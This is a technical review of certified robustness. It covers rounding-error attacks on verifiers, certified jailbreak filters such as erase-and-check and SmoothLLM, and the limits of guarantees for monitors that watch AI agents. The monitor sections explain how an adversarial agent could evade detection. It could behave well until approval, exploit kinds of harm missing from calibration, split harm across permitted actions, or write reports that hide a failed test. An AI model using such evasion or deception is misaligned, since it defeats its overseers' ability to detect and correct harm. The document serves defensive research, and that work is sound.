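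Their own attack exploits the difference between a network's mathematical definition and its behavior on a particular computer. They built networks that work normally under some conditions and misclassify almost everything under others. One was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another had the same drop in accuracy when it processed ten images at a time instead of one, using the same software and type of processor.

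Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups. All ten missed both the hidden behaviour that depended on precision and the hardest version that depended on the order of addition. The precision attack worked in practice, but the hardest order-of-addition version did not take effect in any of the eight computing environments they tried, so it remains a theoretical risk. A verifier's result can therefore be correct for the idealised network but wrong for the deployed one.

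Voráček and Hein (2022) showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that rounding can also invalidate smoothing certificates. The smoothing theorem relies on the noisy copies of two nearby images overlapping so much that no classifier can reliably tell which image a copy came from, but rounding can leave a trace of the original in the copy. For a classifier built to exploit this trace, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26, although an input about 0.8 away received the opposite label. They also describe a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, even though every image has a misclassified version within a distance of 1.

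Voráček and Hein warn that a dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass a regulator's test if it knew the test images in advance. Correcting the rounding errors barely changed the certificates for the ordinary networks they examined.

### Repairs and their cost

The standard repair is to round every bound outward. A program that keeps three digits records 1/3 as the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, and every later calculation rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. Interval bound propagation already works with intervals, so it needs only this change in rounding. Jin and colleagues proved that the lower end of a radius computed this way is safe if the original formula is correct for real numbers. The repair reduced their attack's success rate on random linear classifiers from about 50%, under the looser measurement, to 0%. They reported no running times and left neural networks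 to later work.

Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is easier but unreliable, because rounding errors depend on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with very large input values for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000.

A designer can also account for rounding error in the proof by treating it as a small additional attack on each layer. Voráček and Hein expect this to work well for Lipschitz networks, which can't magnify an error of about 10⁻⁸ by much. For the deep networks normally used with smoothing, the best simple bound on the magnification is between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰, which is too large to be useful.

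Exact arithmetic would avoid rounding, but Jia and Rinard doubt it would be fast enough. The detector would also have to use it, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offered it. Another option is to restrict the network's weights and internal values to a coarse grid, so that rounding the results to the grid removes any error. Jia and Rinard note that researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

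Outward rounding doesn't solve the problem of not knowing how a computer will carry out the network's arithmetic. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation is sound for a running network if the computer always adds in the same order and the verifier uses that order, with the same precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard.

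For smoothing, Voráček and Hein use random integers to pick each noisy pixel value directly from a finite list, with probabilities computed precisely in advance, instead of adding noise in floating point. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the standard method at every radius they tested.

| Images | Standard smoothing | Sound, same noise for every picture | Sound, fresh noise |
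|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

### What a 0.1% failure probability means

Even with perfect arithmetic, a smoothing certificate can be false because it is based on a random sample of noisy copies of the input. The usual 0.1% limit on that risk applies to each input separately. If an attacker submits 1,000 inputs and the defender draws fresh noise for each, the chance of at least one false certificate can be as high as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A million inputs could produce about 1,000 false certificates.

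The actual number will usually be much lower, because 0.001 is a worst case. Suppose 51% of all possible noisy copies of a malicious file would be classified as malware. The detector would certify the file as harmless only if a clear majority of 100,000 sampled copies were classified as harmless, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. Resubmitting the file is therefore pointless unless the true vote is almost exactly tied. If the verdict is right and only the radius is too large, the attacker still has to find a misclassified input between the true radius and the computed one.

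A defender can also reduce the risk by setting the allowed failure probability to one in a billion per input, which keeps the chance of any false certificate among a million inputs to at most 0.1%. With 100,000 copies and a unanimous vote, this lowers the largest possible radius by only about 7%, from 3.81σ to 3.53σ.

These calculations assume that the attacker chooses inputs without knowing the noise. Reusing the same noise for every picture, the faster option in the table, is acceptable for a fixed set of test images. In a deployed detector, an attacker who learned the noise could look for inputs on which it gives a misleading vote, and the 0.001 limit would no longer apply. A detector that faces attackers should therefore use fresh, secret noise, which for ImageNet makes sound smoothing about 15 times as slow as the standard method.

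### How serious the failures are

An attacker who can only submit inputs has little reason to exploit rounding, because the gain is often a tiny fraction of the certified radius. The Shadow Attack showed that much larger changes can pass as natural variations in light. Jin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no certified system in use.

The danger from rounding errors is greater when an outsider supplies the network or a regulator accepts certificates as evidence. It also grows as numerical precision falls. Voráček and Hein put typical rounding errors at about 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻⁴ for 16-bit numbers, which many large models use to save time and memory.

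Verifiers can also be unsound because of programming mistakes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly competition that checks for these. Thirteen verifiers took part, earning 10 points for each correct answer and losing 150 for each incorrect one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved all 150 problems in a set on malware classifiers.

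In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one verifier could get credit for proving a property and another for refuting it. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the limits, and the organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the verifier avoided a penalty, but its counterexample did not count against anyone else's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the result in these borderline cases still depends on how the reference software rounds.

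Two sets of problems specifically test soundness. One has 100 problems with known answers, and the other includes counterexamples that are hard for standard attacks to find. In the main part of the competition, five verifiers gave no incorrect results, and α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result and 3,164 correct ones. The others each gave between 1 and 955 incorrect results. Not all of these are false proofs, because the counts include missing or invalid counterexamples. The developer of the verifier with 955 reported a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with no incorrect results.

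A record without known errors is limited evidence that a verifier is sound. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in a set about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT got full marks because no other verifier had produced a counterexample. But the designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition, so its perfect score could reflect either a better method or an undetected fault.

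In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require verifiers to produce a proof of each property they report as verified. A separate, simpler program could then check each proof, so users would no longer have to trust the verifier's code.

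## Prompt filters with a certificate

Companies that run language models often put a filter in front of the model to block harmful requests. Attackers try to get past it with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed erase-and-check, one of the first prompt filters with a certificate, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Rounding errors hardly affect its proof because the proof does no arithmetic with the network's scores.

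### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues responded to attacks that add a string of tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process, to a harmful request. The attacker finds the string by automated search, and it often looks like gibberish. In earlier work they cite, adding 20 tokens reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to as little as 16%.

Erase-and-check uses an ordinary filter h that labels text as harmful or harmless. It applies h to the prompt and to shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if h labels any of them harmful. The simplest variant erases one token from the end, then two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens.

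Let P be a harmful prompt that h labels harmful, and suppose an attacker appends l tokens to it, where l is at most d. When erase-and-check removes the last l tokens, P remains. Since h labels P harmful, erase-and-check blocks the attacker's prompt. For example, if P has 12 tokens, the attacker adds 6 and d is 10, the procedure checks versions with 18, 17 and so on down to 8 tokens, and the 12-token version is P. If h's output is partly random, erase-and-check is at least as likely to block the attacker's prompt as h is to label P harmful.

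The proof also works when the attacker scatters the added tokens throughout the prompt. The procedure then has to check every version with up to d tokens removed from any positions. One of these versions is missing exactly the tokens the attacker added, so h again checks P.

The certified set therefore contains every prompt an attacker can make by adding up to d tokens to P. As with monotone malware detectors, only "harmful" verdicts have a certificate, so an attacker who gets past the filter doesn't obtain a spoofed certificate.

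Kumar and colleagues also compared erase-and-check with a majority vote over the same shortened versions. They proved that a vote could certify at most d/2 appended tokens, because more than half of the versions would have to look harmful. Erase-and-check needs only one version to look harmful, but this makes false alarms more likely.

### More checks and more false alarms

Covering a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks, one for the full prompt and one for each shortened version. If the attacker can add up to three tokens anywhere and the resulting prompt has 30 tokens, the number of checks is

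1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526,

for the versions with zero, one, two and three tokens missing.

Each check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If h wrongly flags a share f of harmless texts and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in m checks is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. The table gives this probability for f = 0.1%.

| Added tokens covered | Checks for a 30-token prompt | Chance of a false alarm |
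|---|---|---|
| up to 20, at the end | 21 | 2% |
| one block of up to 20, anywhere | 411 | 34% |
| up to 3, scattered | 4,526 | 99% |
| up to 6, scattered | 768,212 | almost 100% |

The number of checks erase-and-check needs to cover a suffix grows in proportion to the suffix's length. Scattered tokens require far more checks, and covering three of them in a 1,000-token prompt would take about 167 million. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025), which proposes a different defence, says erase-and-check requires exponential computation, which is true for scattered tokens but not for a suffix.

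Kumar and colleagues measured much lower false alarm rates than the independence formula suggests. As filters, they tried Llama 2, a general language model instructed to classify prompts, and DistilBERT, a much smaller network trained for the task. When the certificate covered suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly and the DistilBERT version 98%. When it covered up to six scattered tokens, the DistilBERT version labelled 119 of 120 harmless prompts correctly (99.2%).

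One reason is that shortened versions of the same prompt resemble each other, so errors on them are not independent. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT to treat shortened harmless prompts as harmless, and told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was too short and incomplete. Llama 2 still did worse when the added block could be anywhere in the prompt, and the researchers tested blocks of at most 12 tokens.

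The harmless prompts were also easy. ChatGPT wrote them, they averaged about 14 tokens, and a typical one asked about the life of Marie Curie. Many had fewer than 20 tokens to erase, so they needed fewer checks than a longer prompt would. This probably explains why the DistilBERT version took 0.28 seconds per prompt to cover blocks of up to 10 tokens and only 0.30 seconds for blocks of up to 30. Covering scattered tokens became slow even for such short prompts, taking 0.32 seconds for two tokens, 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six.

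Even with a better filter, erase-and-check would raise some false alarms. "How do I make a bomb calorimeter?" is a question about laboratory equipment, but without its last word it is a request that any filter should flag. Erase-and-check would therefore block the original question too. Monotone malware detectors have the same problem when a benign app has every feature of a malicious one.

### What the filter misses in plain form

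The proof does not cover harmful prompts that h fails to recognise in their unaltered form. Erase-and-check may still catch such a prompt if h flags a shortened version, but this is not guaranteed. The certified detection rate is therefore the rate at which h catches unaltered harmful prompts, which Kumar and colleagues report as 92% for Llama 2 and 100% for DistilBERT.

These rates are the same whether the certificate covers one added token or 20, but a larger certified set requires more computation and produces more false alarms. With image classifiers, certified accuracy falls as the radius grows.

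The certificate is valuable when the filter is accurate but fragile. DistilBERT caught all 120 harmful test prompts in plain form, but an automated attack that added 20 tokens got every prompt past it. Erase-and-check provably prevents this failure. Kumar and colleagues also tested a shortcut that checks a random 30% of the shortened versions of each prompt. It caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts, but it has no certificate, and the attack had targeted only the plain filter.

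The 100% figure is weaker evidence about harmful requests in general, because the test prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of blunt requests such as "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb". DistilBERT had trained on 400 other prompts from that collection. Even for requests of this kind, no misses in 120 prompts is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2.5%. An attacker who finds a harmful request that the filter doesn't recognise may not need to add any tokens.

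### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defends the language model without classifying the prompt directly. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and gives every copy to the model. A separate judge decides which responses are harmful, and SmoothLLM returns a response that matches the majority verdict.

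SmoothLLM relies on the observation that gibberish suffixes usually stop working when a few of their characters change. With more than six copies of the prompt, it cut the success rate of a leading suffix attack from 98% to below 1% on the language model Vicuna, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2.

Its guarantee requires a stronger version of this observation. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever k or more of its characters change and succeeds otherwise. Under this assumption, they can calculate the probability α that a single altered copy gets a harmless response. With N copies, SmoothLLM then returns a harmless response with probability

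Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every whole number t from N/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 0.8 and N is 10, the result is 99.4%.

SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only fragile suffixes, and the attacker chooses the suffix, so it is not a certificate in the usual sense. An operator can't tell from a prompt whether its suffix is fragile. Robey and colleagues describe fragility as a simplifying assumption, and report that an adaptive attack they designed was no stronger than existing ones. But on Vicuna and GPT-4, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of an attack that uses a language model to rephrase requests in ordinary sentences, which tend to keep their meaning despite a few typing errors.

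Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption and concluded that it "rarely holds in practice". On Llama 2 and Vicuna, attack success declined gradually as more characters changed. One curve they fitted to the Llama 2 results gives a success rate of 9.7% after ten changed characters and levels off at 4.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one, that a jailbreak survives k or more changes with probability at most ε. In their worked example, an operator who accepts ε = 5% sets k to 6 and needs about ten copies for a 95% chance of stopping the attack. The weaker assumption is more realistic, but ε comes from measurements of known attacks, and they assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. A new attack could have a higher ε, and the 95% would then no longer apply.

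SmoothLLM also makes the model less useful. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each copy, Llama 2's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. SmoothLLM also has to run the model once for each copy.

### Certificates for changed tokens

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that most of the deterministic language-model defences they tested had almost 0% robustness against an adaptive white-box attacker. They also used randomized smoothing to certify harmful-prompt detectors. One of their methods makes copies of the prompt with random tokens replaced, asks a language model whether each copy is harmful, and averages the answers.

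Like the proof for images, their proof uses the worst detector consistent with this average. Suppose the detector flags 95% of the original prompt's copies as harmful. The worst detector flags a set of texts that makes up 95% of those copies but as small a share as possible of the attacked prompt's copies. Choosing the texts is a knapsack problem, the problem of how best to fill a bag of limited size. If even the worst detector flags enough of the attacked prompt's copies, the certificate holds.

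On AdvBench, the average certified radius was 2.02 replaced tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o. It was 6.41 for one based on Llama-3-8B when the attacker could replace tokens only in a padded region at the end of the prompt. Erase-and-check's certificate covers far longer suffixes, but it doesn't cover any replaced tokens within the request itself.

Chen and colleagues also explain why a larger radius is not always better. Twenty added tokens can make a harmful request harmless, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. If a filter flagged the original request and is certified to keep its verdict after those additions, it is guaranteed to flag the harmless version by mistake.

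Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, claim much better results. Their method shows a language model many random selections of the prompt's tokens and takes a majority vote. They report a certified accuracy of 73.5% on harmful prompts when each selection keeps 70% of the tokens and an attacker can change five tokens.

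Cheng and colleagues' own proof contradicts the median radius of 28 that they report. Let ρ be the probability that a random selection contains none of the changed tokens. Their theorem requires the winning verdict's share of the vote to exceed the other's by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof derives a stricter condition, 2 − 2ρ. If selections keep 70% of the tokens, a single changed token gives ρ = 0.3, so the required lead is 1.4, which is impossible because a lead cannot exceed 1. The changed token appears in 70% of the selections and could decide 70% of the votes, so no prompt can have a valid certificate at this setting, even for one changed token. Keeping only 10% of the tokens would allow a radius of at most six.

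### Certificates for whole conversations

An attacker can also spread a jailbreak over several messages. If a model stays safe in each turn with probability at least p, whatever happened in earlier turns, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. For p = 0.95 and ten turns, this lower bound is only about 60%.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by sorting conversations into groups with similar content. A model may be very safe while a conversation stays within one group and less safe when it moves to another. In one of the paper's examples, the worst single turn is 90% safe, so the simple bound for 20 turns is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If 17 of the turns stay within a group and are 98% safe, and three move between groups and are 70% safe, the bound rises to 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or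 24%.

The certified set allows up to five character edits to a reference message in each turn. The table compares the resulting lower bounds with the share of test conversations that stayed safe when an attacker escalated gradually from innocent to harmful requests.

| Model | Bound, 5 turns | Stayed safe, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Stayed safe, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 28% | 46% | 8% | 30% |
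| LLaMA-2-7B | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |

Even the best bound allows GPT-4o to become unsafe in 45% of five-turn conversations. The bounds are also less certain than "certified" suggests. The theorem requires worst-case values over all safe states and permitted messages, but Liu and colleagues estimated some of them from samples, which may miss the worst case. They also formed the groups from safe conversations, which they acknowledge may not cover the states an attacker reaches.

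The gradual attack changes the meaning of the messages, so it falls outside the certified set and doesn't test the guarantee. Liu and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee against such attacks.

### Rewording and other kinds of certified set

As with paraphrased spam, rewording a request usually takes it outside any certified set based on counting characters or tokens, and erasing tokens won't recover the original. If the plain filter recognises the new wording, erase-and-check protects that wording against added tokens too. That recognition depends on the filter's ordinary accuracy, which no certificate covers.

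In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the lack of a natural measure of how close two texts are in meaning. They therefore define the certified set inside the classifier, where texts with similar meanings tend to have similar numerical representations. They took the representations of 10,000 toxic texts, drew boxes around them, and checked whether the classifier would flag every point in each box.

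This check is easy because it involves only the classifier's last layer, where interval bound propagation gives the exact lowest score in each box. All three classifiers tested, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, failed it for every arrangement of boxes. But a failure doesn't prove that a toxic text can evade the classifier, because a box may include points that no text produces. Kezins and colleagues could not turn the failing points back into prompts.

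They also modelled the toxic representations as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and calculated the probability that a point drawn from the clusters would be flagged. This probability, the coverage, was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its coverage to 100% but probably also caused more false alarms. These probabilities apply to toxic texts that resemble the sample, and an attacker can look for texts that don't.

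A certificate can cover the model's output instead of the prompt. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a chatbot built for a narrow task, such as customer support, produces text outside its intended domain, even if a user is trying to make it do so. With such a bound, developers don't need to list every way of wording a request. The bound is less useful for a general-purpose assistant, whose intended domain includes most subjects, and it doesn't rule out harmful answers within the domain.

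## What a guarantee for an AI misbehaviour monitor would have to cover

Unlike a prompt filter, a misbehaviour monitor watches the AI itself for signs of harmful conduct in its outputs, actions or internal states. The monitor is often another AI model. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use them during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Many monitored AIs are agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email program, a database or a payment system. The adversary may be an outsider who manipulates the agent, or the agent itself if it pursues a goal its operator did not intend.

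### No original to measure from

Most certificates for images, files and texts cover the inputs near a given input. This makes sense when an attacker alters something harmful, such as a working piece of malware, to get it past a detector. But a monitored AI writes each email or program from scratch, so there is no unaltered harmful version at a known distance from the one the monitor sees.

An operator could still compute a certified radius for the output. Suppose an agent writes a report that conceals a failed test, and the monitor labels the report honest. A certificate might prove that changing up to six words would not change the label. The proof would be valid, but it would not be evidence that the report is honest. Mangal and colleagues' defence of certificates for attacked images doesn't help here, because it assumes that an unattacked original exists within distance ε of the input.

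Distance certificates are still useful when a third party alters something the agent reads. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page, the page without them is the original from which the change can be measured, and a method like erase-and-check could cover short additions. But the guarantee would apply only to the agent's input, not to its conduct.

### Statistical bounds on missed detections

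A statistical guarantee limits how often the monitor misses harmful cases on average, so it does not need an original input to compare against. In conformal risk control, a common method, the operator runs the monitor on known harmful cases and uses the scores to set the alarm threshold.

Suppose a monitor scores 99 harmful cases and the operator sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, flagging everything at or above it. A new harmful case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the new case only if it ranks among the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%. The proof works for any monitor, whether or not anyone understands how it works.

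The proof requires the calibration cases and the future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) states this condition for camera-based fire alarms. Fires don't adapt to the camera, so the condition is at least plausible there, though moving the camera from a kitchen to a forest would violate it.

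The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A related method, the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, instead limits the miss rate with high probability. With 59 harmful cases and the threshold set at their lowest score, the operator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no more than 5%.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) applies risk control to language models and lets the operator choose which type of monitoring error to limit. In a test on factual accuracy, the rate of missed factual errors stayed at the chosen level, but a strict limit caused many false alarms. The monitor raised more false alarms for Claude, which made fewer factual errors, than for Mistral. The paper contrasts this method with a type of sequential test that limits only false alarms, so a monitor using that test could miss every harmful output and still meet its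 guarantee.

Some formal results for monitors limit neither false positives nor false negatives. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring and regulating AI risk, includes theorems about how well its policies learn, but states that these do not bound dangerous false negatives. Its results about detecting and containing harm separately assume that its interventions work.

A guarantee should also state whether its error rate applies to each step or to each task, because a low rate per step can be a high rate per task. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, a harmless task of 200 steps has an 87% chance of raising at least one alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) examines which claims about alarms a single evaluation can support, for monitors that read an agent's internal activations.

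### When the adversary chooses the cases

Even a 5% miss rate per attempt can make a miss likely if an adversary tries many times. If attempts are independent and the monitor misses each with probability m, the chance that it misses at least one of k attempts is 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ.

| Miss rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
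| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To have at most a 5% chance of missing any of 100 attempts, the monitor would need a miss rate of about 0.05% per attempt. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 5,800 harmful calibration cases, even if the threshold were set at the lowest score among them. A threshold that low would probably flag much harmless behaviour.

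The operator's response to an alarm can change these figures a lot. If the attempts come one after another and the operator permanently shuts the agent down the first time the monitor catches one, harm gets through only if the monitor misses the first attempt, which has a 5% chance. If the operator only blocks the attempts the monitor catches and lets the agent continue, about five of the 100 succeed. But permanent shutdown is hard to sustain if false alarms are frequent, and it may come too late if many copies of the agent act at once.

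Independence is also an optimistic assumption. Suppose one kind of harm makes up 5% of the calibration cases, and the monitor always misses it but catches everything else. The 5% bound is correct for cases drawn at random. But if an adversary uses only that kind of harm, the monitor misses every attempt, because the future cases no longer have the same mix of harms as the calibration cases.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a related limit on tests that end when a system is approved. The adversary in the theorem can interfere with the system but does nothing until approval. Up to that point, the evaluator sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, so no test can tell the two apart. Suppose approval permits H further tasks without inspection, and interference raises the rate of harmful events from p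 to v. The expected number of extra harmful events is then

H(v − p) × (the probability that an unattacked system is approved).

If a system has a 95% chance of approval and its rate of harmful events then rises from 1% to 10%, the expected result is about 86 extra events over 1,000 tasks. A stricter test lowers this figure only if it also rejects more unattacked systems. The test's error guarantee still holds, because it concerns systems that already have a high rate of harmful events during the assessment. Singh compares the problem to defeat devices in cars that met emissions limits only during official tests.

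The theorem assumes that the adversary can tell when approval happens, that nobody can withdraw the approval, and that nobody inspects the system afterwards. Operators can change the last two conditions. Singh also analyses a monitor that keeps running and can permanently revoke the approval. With this monitor, the number of harmful events above a chosen reference rate grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of tasks, instead of in proportion to it. In an experiment, continued monitoring cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, even though the adversary could see the monitor's rule and its running score. One drawback was that the system carried out fewer tasks.

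This stronger guarantee assumes that a trusted scorer correctly records whether each task ended in a harmful event. That assumption is reasonable when the event is a bank transfer to the wrong account, but much less so when it is deception or subtly faulty code, which the monitor may not recognise even afterwards.

A statistical bound also applies only to the behaviour that reaches the monitor. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports gaps in the coverage of the system OpenAI used to watch its own agents. If 90% of harmful actions reach a monitor and it misses 5% of those, the overall miss rate is 14.5%.

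### Certificates for internal states

Some monitors use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the AI's internal activations. The box method of Kezins and colleagues, which they applied to toxicity filters, would also work for a linear probe. It checks whether the classifier labels every point in a region of the activation space "harmful". Even a successful proof would apply only to activations in that region, and would not show whether the next harmful action will produce activations inside it.

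Their classifiers did badly on that second question. For the filter based on Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three, a single box drawn around known toxic texts contained only 23% of new ones. Kinds of harm missing from the examples, such as privacy violations, get no certificate.

Excess empty space in the boxes only partly explains the failed certificates. Some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.07, far below the alarm threshold. Judging by its published precision, the BERT filter flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts at the lower threshold that gave it full coverage, compared with six at the original threshold.

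### Checking actions against written rules

Rules about actions avoid some of these problems. An agent that wants to pay a refund has to call a payment tool, and a separate program can inspect the call before anything happens. Suppose a company wants its agent to verify a customer's identity before paying. In logical form, the rule is

refund(c, t) ⇒ there is a time s < t with verified(c, s), for every customer c and time t.

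The checker keeps a log of the agent's calls and blocks any call that would break this rule. An empty log satisfies the rule, and every call the checker allows preserves it, so every log the agent can produce satisfies it. The guarantee involves no distance or probability, and it holds for any prompt and any model, including an adversarial one.

Two recent systems work this way. Agent-C, from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), translates rules about the order of actions into first-order logic and restricts the agent to calls that satisfy them. Its reported conformance was 100% on several benchmarks. *Soteria* (2026) combines a checker with a plan that it verifies in advance, so the agent has a permitted way to continue after a blocked call. It had no violations on 207 tasks with four language models.

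A correct checker should produce perfect conformance, so its effect on the agent's work is more informative. Agents using Soteria completed 1.7 times as many tasks as those using the best alternative methods. Blocking alone can produce much worse results. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, 2026), a survey of research on rules for agents, describes a study in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

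The guarantee assumes that every action passes through the checker, that the log is accurate, and that the tools work as described. For example, if the identity check accepts anyone, the agent can follow the refund rule and still pay a thief.

The rules can also be wrong. Agent-C and Soteria can both use a language model to translate written policies into logic, and a checker will enforce a mistranslated rule as reliably as a correct one. Dantas calls specification the bottleneck and reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations had the right meaning. That benchmark used a language for planning problems, so Agent-C and Soteria may have different error rates.

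### Harm made up of permitted actions

Even a correct set of rules can permit a harmful combination of actions. If a rule limits each payment to $500, an agent can still make 100 payments of $500. A limit on the daily total would prevent this, but someone has to anticipate the problem and add that limit. Dantas finds that the guarantees of current runtime monitors cover only single steps or short horizons, and ranks ensuring the safety of whole plans among the most important open problems.

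Other combinations are harder to exclude. Suppose an agent may read customer records and email suppliers. A rule can forbid emails that copy a record word for word. But to stop the agent from paraphrasing a record, the checker has to interpret the email, which brings back the problem of classifying text. A ban on all emails after the agent reads any record could be proved to hold, but it might make the agent useless.

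Conversations are harder still, because almost everything the AI does is text. *SpecGuard* (2026), which checks dialogues against formal rules, points out that designers of self-driving cars can formalise traffic law, but nothing similar exists for safe conversation. Rules that are too broad penalise harmless discussions of sensitive subjects, while narrower ones can miss attacks spread over innocent-looking messages.

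### Permissions and scores that cannot fall

Taking away a permission is simpler than judging how the agent uses it. If an agent has no access to the payroll system, none of its own tool calls can change a salary. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal for proving that AI systems are safe, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) list several guarantees of this type that they consider achievable in the near term. Their examples include machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time.

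The proof is then about access-control software or a chip, which is far simpler than a language model. It still assumes that the hardware works as designed and that nobody with broader access acts on the agent's behalf. It does not cover what the agent is still allowed to do, and a useful agent needs many permissions.

Monotone scores suit a monitor that reads a growing log. If the monitor scores each action separately and keeps the highest score, the monotonicity theorem used for malware detectors implies that an agent can't remove a flag by adding harmless actions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* mentions earlier work that flags an output if any step crosses a threshold. That rule has the same property as long as later steps cannot change the scores of earlier ones.

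This guarantee assumes that the agent can't delete or rewrite log entries. It doesn't cover an agent that replaces a suspicious action with a less suspicious one, or that spreads the harm over many low-scoring steps. Adding up the scores would catch some gradual harm, but it would also raise false alarms on long tasks. If each harmless step adds 0.01 and the alarm sounds at 5, every task raises an alarm by its 500th step. Evidence of innocence can't lower the score, so deleting a database scores no lower when the log shows that its owner asked for it.

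### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what an AI does to the world, not just its tool calls. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The proof may be absolute or may put an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Only outputs that pass the verifier take effect.

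Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Specifications range from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every situation. Handwritten rules for limited properties, such as the refund rule, are level 3. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that cause failures, is level 4. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong guarantees.

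They argue that testing can't provide enough confidence in a powerful AI. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. In their view, developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to show that the risk is below a stated limit, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

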